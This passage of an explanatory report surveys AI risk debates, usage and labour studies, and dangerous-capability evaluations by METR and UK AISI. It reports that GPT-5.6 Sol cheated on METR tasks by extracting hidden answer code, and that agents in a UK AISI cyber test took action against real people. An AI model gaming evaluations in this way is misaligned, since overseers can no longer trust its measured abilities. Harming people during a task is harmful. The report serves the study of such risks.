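An alignment researcher and a regulator can therefore agree that safety matters and still want to hire different people for different work. Wallsten blames these different meanings for summits and bills that address different problems. He is promoting a proposal for a new institute, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year, and he supports the four meanings with only a few examples. His four meanings are still useful, but the list may be incomplete. None of them clearly includes discrimination, although "bias" was one of the search terms for safety in the count of company and university papers described in the previous section. Leaving that term out would make universities seem to do less safety research than they do.

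### Which risks should come first?

These lists reflect three broad positions on which risks should come first. Few people hold any of them in a pure form, and many who prioritize one set of risks also work on the others.

The view that **catastrophic risks** should come first is strong at the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and METR. It also guides much of the work at UK AISI and on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it.

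The main argument is that, while engineers could make aircraft safer by studying crashes, nobody could learn from human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Even a small chance of either would then justify a lot of work in advance. People who hold this view also worry that competition discourages caution, because a developer that delays a model to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

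The chance of a catastrophe from AI remains very uncertain. In the survey, experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing one by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and about 12% if they took cost-effective precautions. Such percentages mean very little without the definitions behind them. A catastrophe in the survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are hardly equivalent. An earlier tournament asked about human extinction instead, and forecasters put the chance of AI causing it this century at about 3%.

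The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the AI Now Institute are strong centres of the view that AI's present harms should come first. Supporters of this view point to facial recognition that leads police to the wrong person, automated decisions that people cannot appeal, and employers who use software to watch their staff. These harms already have victims, and researchers can document them without predicting what future systems will do.

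Critics of the focus on catastrophe make two main objections. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that fears of losing control of AI assume that it works, when many systems in use fail at their basic task. Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that talk of future threats to human existence hides the damage AI is doing now. The first objection is somewhat weaker now because frontier models can do much that they couldn't do in 2022, but it still holds for the products that many public agencies and employers buy.

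People who prioritize catastrophic risks reply that the harms of today's systems are weak evidence of how dangerous much more capable ones would be. They add that waiting for victims is a poor policy if the first disaster might be irreversible. Both sides have a point, since evidence of present harm is a good reason to act on it but doesn't justify ignoring other risks.

**AI as normal technology.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The position's main base is Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so because organisations had to learn new ways of working. They expect the same of AI and think people can keep control of it by familiar means, such as audits,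 monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose plans to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands, because this would concentrate power and make any failure there more damaging. One of their examples is almost identical to the bank scam. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so they think the best defences are outside the model, in email filters for example. This seems right for a single message, but it is less convincing when the developer can see one customer requesting thousands of fake bank warnings.

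People who worry about catastrophe have a stronger reply, which is that slow adoption across the economy wouldn't stop one group from using a model to make a weapon, or slow down AI systems that speed up research inside the company that built them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that forecasts of these harms are too uncertain to justify drastic restrictions, which have dangers of their own. The dispute is therefore about how much damage AI could do before most people have adopted it.

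Narayanan and Kapoor have more in common with the researchers who put present harms first. They too worry about discrimination, inequality and the power of large companies, and their book *AI Snake Oil* criticizes prediction software that doesn't work. But they want useful AI to spread, and see excessive regulation as harmful. The AI Now Institute pays more attention to who decides whether AI should spread at all, and from its point of view even a normal technology can be unjust.

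The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues didn't divide along these lines. The five risks they rated most severe included concerns from each of the three positions: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, no risk was chosen by more than 27% of them. Over-reliance on AI came eighth by that measure but only 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that the experts may have been choosing more noticeable risks outside their own fields, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about.

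### How far apart are safety and ethics research?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares 3,555 papers from "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, both researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in March 2026 and have since revised it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind and helped write its 2022 taxonomy.

The ethics half consists of all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference, so the researchers assembled the other 1,780 from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individuals, including work that no journal had reviewed. The collection ends in July 2025 and leaves out "sociotechnical AI safety", which combines safety research with social science. The researchers considered that label too vague, but one would expect the two fields to meet there, so leaving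 it out probably makes them look further apart.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first compared the words used in titles and abstracts. They then drew up categories of risks and solutions, and one of the two researchers assigned up to three to each paper.

Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Only the ethics papers used words about racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and a person's ability to challenge an automated decision. Words about catastrophic risk or backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden weakness in a model, appeared only in the safety papers.

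Both fields also study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, how to govern AI, and how to prevent malicious use. Their strongest common interest is teaching machines what people value, but a safety researcher may ask whether a model follows the preferences it has learned, while an ethicist may ask whose preferences they were. Nobody independently checked these category labels, so small differences between subjects shouldn't carry much weight.

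To find out how the fields treat each other, the researchers had a language model read each available paper and score it twice from one to four. One score was for how directly a paper dealt with the other field's views, and the other for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores of three or four counted as high, which gave four groups:

| Group | Deals with the other field's views | Combines the two fields' ideas | Papers |
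|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Much | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Much | Much | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Much | Little | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on a better way to find errors in a model would count as disengaged because it never mentions ethics, and most papers in any science don't discuss the disputes of neighboring fields.

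The smaller groups show more about how the two fields relate. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but only about 1.5% of them did. Safety papers were more likely to combine ideas from both. But the counts are small, and the scoring is uncertain. The researchers checked all the papers that the model first put in the three small groups, but only 100 of the disengaged ones. Their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgments. This is a sensible way to correct careless mistakes, but it means the final agreement wasn't independent.

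The 59 bridging papers, which dealt closely with the other field, mostly discussed values and governance. None of them dealt with making models robust against attack or unusual inputs, whereas about 20% of the disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as a missed opportunity, because a safeguard designed for one purpose can work against another. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy had already warned that methods for reducing toxic language could bias a model against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to study such conflicts together and find out who is harmed by them.

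## Who finds out how AI is used?

Companies hold the usage data from their own products, and some publish summaries. University researchers usually have to rely on surveys, experiments, payroll records and the few sets of conversations that users have donated or that have become public. Usage data show what people ask for but little about what comes of it, so researchers who study outcomes need another record, such as a payroll or a list of the software that a team released. Neither group publishes much about AI in use, so a handful of studies have a lot of influence.

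### How Anthropic studies conversations

Anthropic analyses conversations with a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced it, compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. A model does the reading, so human reviewers don't have to go through millions of private conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper about extracting private information from such systems, describes the main safeguards:

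1. A model reads each conversation and writes short notes on it, such as what the user requested. Its instructions are to leave out anything that could identify the user.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with few users or few conversations (fewer than 50, for example).
4. A model grades the summary of each cluster for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary with names or locations in it gets a 1, and one with only general details gets a 5.

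Suppose a tenant asks Claude for help with a letter about damp in her flat. The note on her request might read "wants to write a complaint to a landlord". If enough other people made similar requests, Anthropic's analysts would see a cluster of housing complaints and its size, but not her name or address.

The Anthropic Economic Index uses privacy-preserving analysis of this kind to study work. Anthropic explains that Claude answers the same questions about each conversation in the sample. They cover how complex the task was, how much skill it took, how much Claude decided by itself, whether the task succeeded, and whether it was for work, study or personal use. Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks, and tasks to the occupations that usually involve them, so that it can compare AI use with official wage data.

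Earlier editions each sampled a single week. Anthropic's March edition (2026) covered 5 to 12 February, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the sample contained one million conversations. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and found that about 35% were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Programmers mostly use a separate product, Claude Code, where people delegate more. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

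Some of the results serve as a check on the method, and the labels evidently reflect real patterns of use. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they fell sharply on the 16th.

Labels for occupations are less certain, because Anthropic doesn't know what its users do for a living. A shop owner who asks for a marketing plan would count towards marketing managers. The index also misses some business use. It includes requests that companies' software sends to Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API), but not requests sent through another provider. Outsiders can redo the index's calculations from the data Anthropic publishes, but they can't check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly, because they don't have them.

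In April 2026 Anthropic added a survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The people who handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This may only be because enthusiasts delegate more, which Anthropic concedes it can't entirely rule out. The survey is a poor guide to what workers in general expect, because about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

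### What OpenAI found about ChatGPT

OpenAI's economists studied ChatGPT use with David Deming of Harvard. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the period from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time it reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. It found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Here too, software classified the conversations. Deming brings outside expertise and has a reputation to protect, but readers still depend on OpenAI for the data.

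National Review, citing the paper, reported that writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. About two-thirds of all writing requests were for ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text the user supplied. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming.

That last figure is easy to misuse because the study covers only ChatGPT as a consumer product. It leaves out companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software through the API, and many programmers use AI through coding tools built this way. In Anthropic's June data, code and technical work made up about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations, not counting Claude Code. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since they are about a year apart and one counts messages while the other counts conversations. Still, someone who took ChatGPT's users as typical would conclude that AI matters little to programming,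 the opposite of what they would conclude from Claude's users.

### Are young workers losing out?

The best-known university study of AI and jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records rather than conversations with AI. The records cover millions of American workers up to June 2026 and come from the payroll company ADP, whose research arm works with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, the original 2025 version combined the records, which give each worker's age and detailed occupation, with measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI, then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations.

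The study's August 2026 update found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of less exposed workers of the same age. This gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, the same gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones fell by about 11%. Some of the gap could also come from people employers never hired.

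Deming doubts that AI caused the decline in junior hiring. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out, and that remote work is a likelier explanation. OPB also cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), although the Stanford team had already tried to control for other economic shocks.

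Unemployment figures give the sceptics more support. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that recent graduates were already doing worse than other workers before the pandemic, and again from early 2021. In September 2023 only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years for both young graduates and young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

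However, these figures don't refute the payroll study, because they measure something else. About 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly, so a shortage of jobs in a few exposed occupations might not show up in the average. Some young people who would have become programmers may also have found other work, which would leave the unemployment rate unchanged.

Deming's point about timing is harder to answer. AI can't have caused a decline that began before companies had it. But remote work spread during the pandemic, and it isn't obvious why its effect on young workers would have kept growing into 2026. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, so the two causes are hard to separate with payroll data. The cause of the gap is still unsettled, though the gap is very well documented.

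### Does AI make software developers more productive?

AI's effect on productivity is easiest to study in software, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. Even so, the findings vary widely. Most respondents to Anthropic's survey, many of them in computing, said AI made them faster. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but experienced developers working on open-source projects were 19% slower. Two large studies from 2026 help explain the disagreement.

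*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, obtained the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied data but took no part in the analysis.

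Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But other things also changed at the company over those months, so he and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change among other developers whose AI use stayed the same. If her output rose by 50% while theirs rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be an increase of about 36% (1.5 divided by 1.1).

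The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers gained about 12% when they started using the tools, and more as they kept using them. Two stricter calculations gave gains of about 14% and 18%, and the second wasn't statistically significant. The researchers think the stricter methods understate the gain, because the rapid growth of early 2026 is counted as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI. The tools weren't assigned at random, so the true figure remains uncertain. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for other firms, because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

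The volume of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers didn't undo changes more often, which suggests that quality didn't drop suddenly, but defects that take longer to surface wouldn't show up in that measure.

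He and colleagues could count changes to the code but could not measure their value to customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with internal Microsoft data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

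The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version of the software that is ready to use.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
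| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

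Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and finishing it, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because the people who review and finish the work become the bottleneck.

In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the supply of new apps has grown to varying degrees since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown. A larger share of new apps now fails to attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

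So a manager who counts pull requests and an economist who counts releases can report very different gains from AI and both be right. The studies also cover different software. The GitHub data largely miss programs that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, and the company in the first study sells to businesses. Its customers may have gained more from the extra code than app store users did, but pull request counts don't measure that benefit.

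### When a company measures its own research

Some questions about AI use concern the AI companies themselves, especially how much of the work of building new models their existing models now do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. That is correct, and it means the companies have to assess themselves.

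In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate the figure, and if the rating model changed between February and August, that change could account for some of the increase. Outsiders could test for this if they were able to rate a random sample of the same work. Until then, the index is mainly useful for showing the direction of change, though measurement error probably doesn't explain all of such a steep rise.

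An outside test from the same summer had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and separate computing time for experiments. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

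Both graders rejected the agents' papers, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including debugging their computers and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' scientific judgment was much worse. They started with reasonable ideas, dropped them after small and weak tests, and wrote up negative results. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

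Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped lead the project, and the result suits their position. But they recorded predictions in advance and published the reviews, along with the logs for one of the two questions, so other experts can dispute the grades. Newer models have since come out, and the team plans to test some of them.

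The two results are compatible because much of the work inside an AI company is engineering or improving a known score, which agents do well. A model could lead a quarter of that work and still fail to answer an open research question by itself. If so, Anthropic's index would be a poor basis for forecasting when AI can replace researchers, though many readers will be tempted to use it that way.

### Should outsiders get access to usage data?

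One way to meet Strauss and colleagues' demand that companies share some of their records is to offer researchers access in tiers, with stricter safeguards for more detailed data. Such a scheme might work as follows:

- Anyone could download summary tables, as they already can with the Economic Index.
- Researchers approved by an independent body could submit questions. Software at the company would run them on the conversations and return only totals.
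- A few researchers could read samples of conversations, without names, on secure computers from which they couldn't copy anything.

The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a conversation can identify someone even without a name in it. *CLIOPATRA* warns that even summaries may not be safe. Stronger protection also makes the data less useful for studying harm. A rule that drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations would hide a dangerous habit that only 30 people had, and rare but serious harms are among the best reasons to want access. Totals alone are therefore unlikely to be enough, and some researchers would need the third kind of access.

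Companies also have reason to worry about liability. If a researcher leaked conversations, users might sue the company that shared them. If a researcher found that a chatbot had encouraged people to hurt themselves, the finding could become evidence in court. Contracts and penalties for researchers can deal with much of the risk from leaks. The risk that findings become evidence is a weak argument against access, since it amounts to saying that companies are safer if nobody studies the harm, but it explains why few would share conversations voluntarily.

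Private agreements already allow some of this research. ADP shares payroll records with Stanford, and Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's internal data. Either company could have refused. The software company that He and colleagues studied remains anonymous, and they can't share its data, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. Voluntary access works fairly well for questions about productivity, where a company can hope for good results, but it is much less likely to produce a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

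## How do institutes measure and reduce catastrophic risks?

Researchers first work out how a model could contribute to a disaster, then test whether it has the necessary abilities. If the abilities reach a certain level, the developer adds safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies do most of this work on their own models, while government institutes and nonprofits run the best-known independent tests. These tests have become fairly good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that it can't.

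### From a threat to a safety case

Researchers begin by describing a path to severe harm, which they call a threat model. For example, someone with no scientific training who wanted to make and release a dangerous virus would have to find a method, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. An AI model adds to the danger only where it gets him past a step he would otherwise fail. Governments have an advantage in this work because their security agencies know how real attackers operate and can't publish much of that knowledge. Universities and nonprofits mostly contribute subject experts and the broader lists of risks described earlier.

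Institutes then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do the crucial step or help a person do it. The cheapest kind is a written exam. A better one has the model carry out the task in a simulated environment, and the most expensive compares people who have the model with people who don't. Companies run the most tests because they have the model first and can test it throughout training. UK AISI and METR do much of the independent testing because developers give them access that few university researchers get, including access to versions without the usual safeguards.

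The third step is to set a threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must do more to reduce risk. Companies set these thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so the company that a low threshold would burden also decides where to put it. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none reached High in AI self-improvement.

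A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. These include training it to refuse certain requests, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, limits on who may use the riskiest functions, and security against theft of the model. Companies do nearly all of this, because nobody else can retrain or monitor a closed model. University researchers can still develop safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

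The last step is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. For an AI model, the simplest argument is that the model can't cause the harm in question, but fewer safety cases can rely on this alone as models improve. If the model can cause the harm, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will stop nearly everyone who tries, which takes evidence about the safeguards as well as the model. The developer usually writes the safety case because it holds most of the evidence.

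### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

AI models do well on written biology tests, and some outperform experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether the models also help beginners with laboratory work. The trial, the largest of its kind, had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The research organisation Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

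An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked on the same five tasks, which together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial causes no known disease. Participants were given no method and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

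The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better in some other respects. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that a beginner can't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

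Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between those two figures. A multiplier of 1 would mean that AI makes no difference. Suppose 20 out of 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone. The best estimate is then that 28 would succeed with AI, but the true number could plausibly be as low as 15 or as high as 52. (The direct comparison for the core sequence has a wider interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. That both end at 2.62 is a coincidence.)

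There are good reasons to find this reassuring. About 95% of the participants with AI failed, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, eight weeks and models without filters. Participants also did not have to do some difficult parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up the laboratory.

However, the trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so much lower that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old by now. GPT-5 arrived partway through the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

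The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not give beginners a virologist's skills. It can't support a safety case for a model released in late 2026. It also didn't include people with some training, who are better at recognising a wrong answer and might gain more from a model that is sometimes right. The finding most likely to last is about how to test models, since those that did very well on written tests gave only modest help in a laboratory.

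### An attack on a simulated company

Cyberattacks are easier to test because a model can attempt an entire attack by itself on a simulated network. UK AISI built one such network, called The Last Ones, which represents a small company. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

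Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

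With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six may be partly luck. The average number of steps is less affected by luck because it also counts the steps in failed attempts.

The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on seven earlier models, reports that each tenfold increase in the token budget brought a similar gain in performance, with no sign of levelling off. Scores from different studies aren't always comparable. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses data from this test but groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

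This network was easier to attack than many real ones because the attacker already had access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

The institute then built harder simulations, such as Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted weaknesses. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The simulation had taken five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks had a median cost of $168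 and a median time of 15.4 hours.

UK AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve them. That is probably true of the models' abilities, but it doesn't mean that a well-defended company is in at least this much danger. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security staff, an important Windows defence was off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems more easily than the designers had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's security, cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in a RAND report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that tests now probably need active defenders, though these make a test much more complex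 and expensive.

The tests themselves carry risks. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them took action against real people, and resumed most testing around the start of October.

### How long a task can a model complete?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures how much work a model can do by itself. This matters for the worry that AI systems will speed up their own development beyond anyone's control. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

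To find it, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

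A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster at tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

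METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. On the new set, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. These figures are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.

In May, METR added a warning that the measure was unreliable above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, few remain that can show where its success begins to fall.

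Cheating posed a further problem for METR in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours.

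METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. This judgement seems reasonable, but the measurement designed to inform it contributed very little.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more trustworthy than estimates of a single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. UK AISI uses a similar measure for cyber tasks. In February it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and two newer models have since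 exceeded that trend.

Even so, a steadily doubling time horizon doesn't necessarily mean that ability is improving steadily. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. A jump from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than one from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

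METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that forecasts based on the time horizon greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. METR had long acknowledged the difference, and it has begun to test messier work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on abilities that matter for AI research and warned that these were getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered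 none of the tests useful.

### Can AI agents make other models safer?

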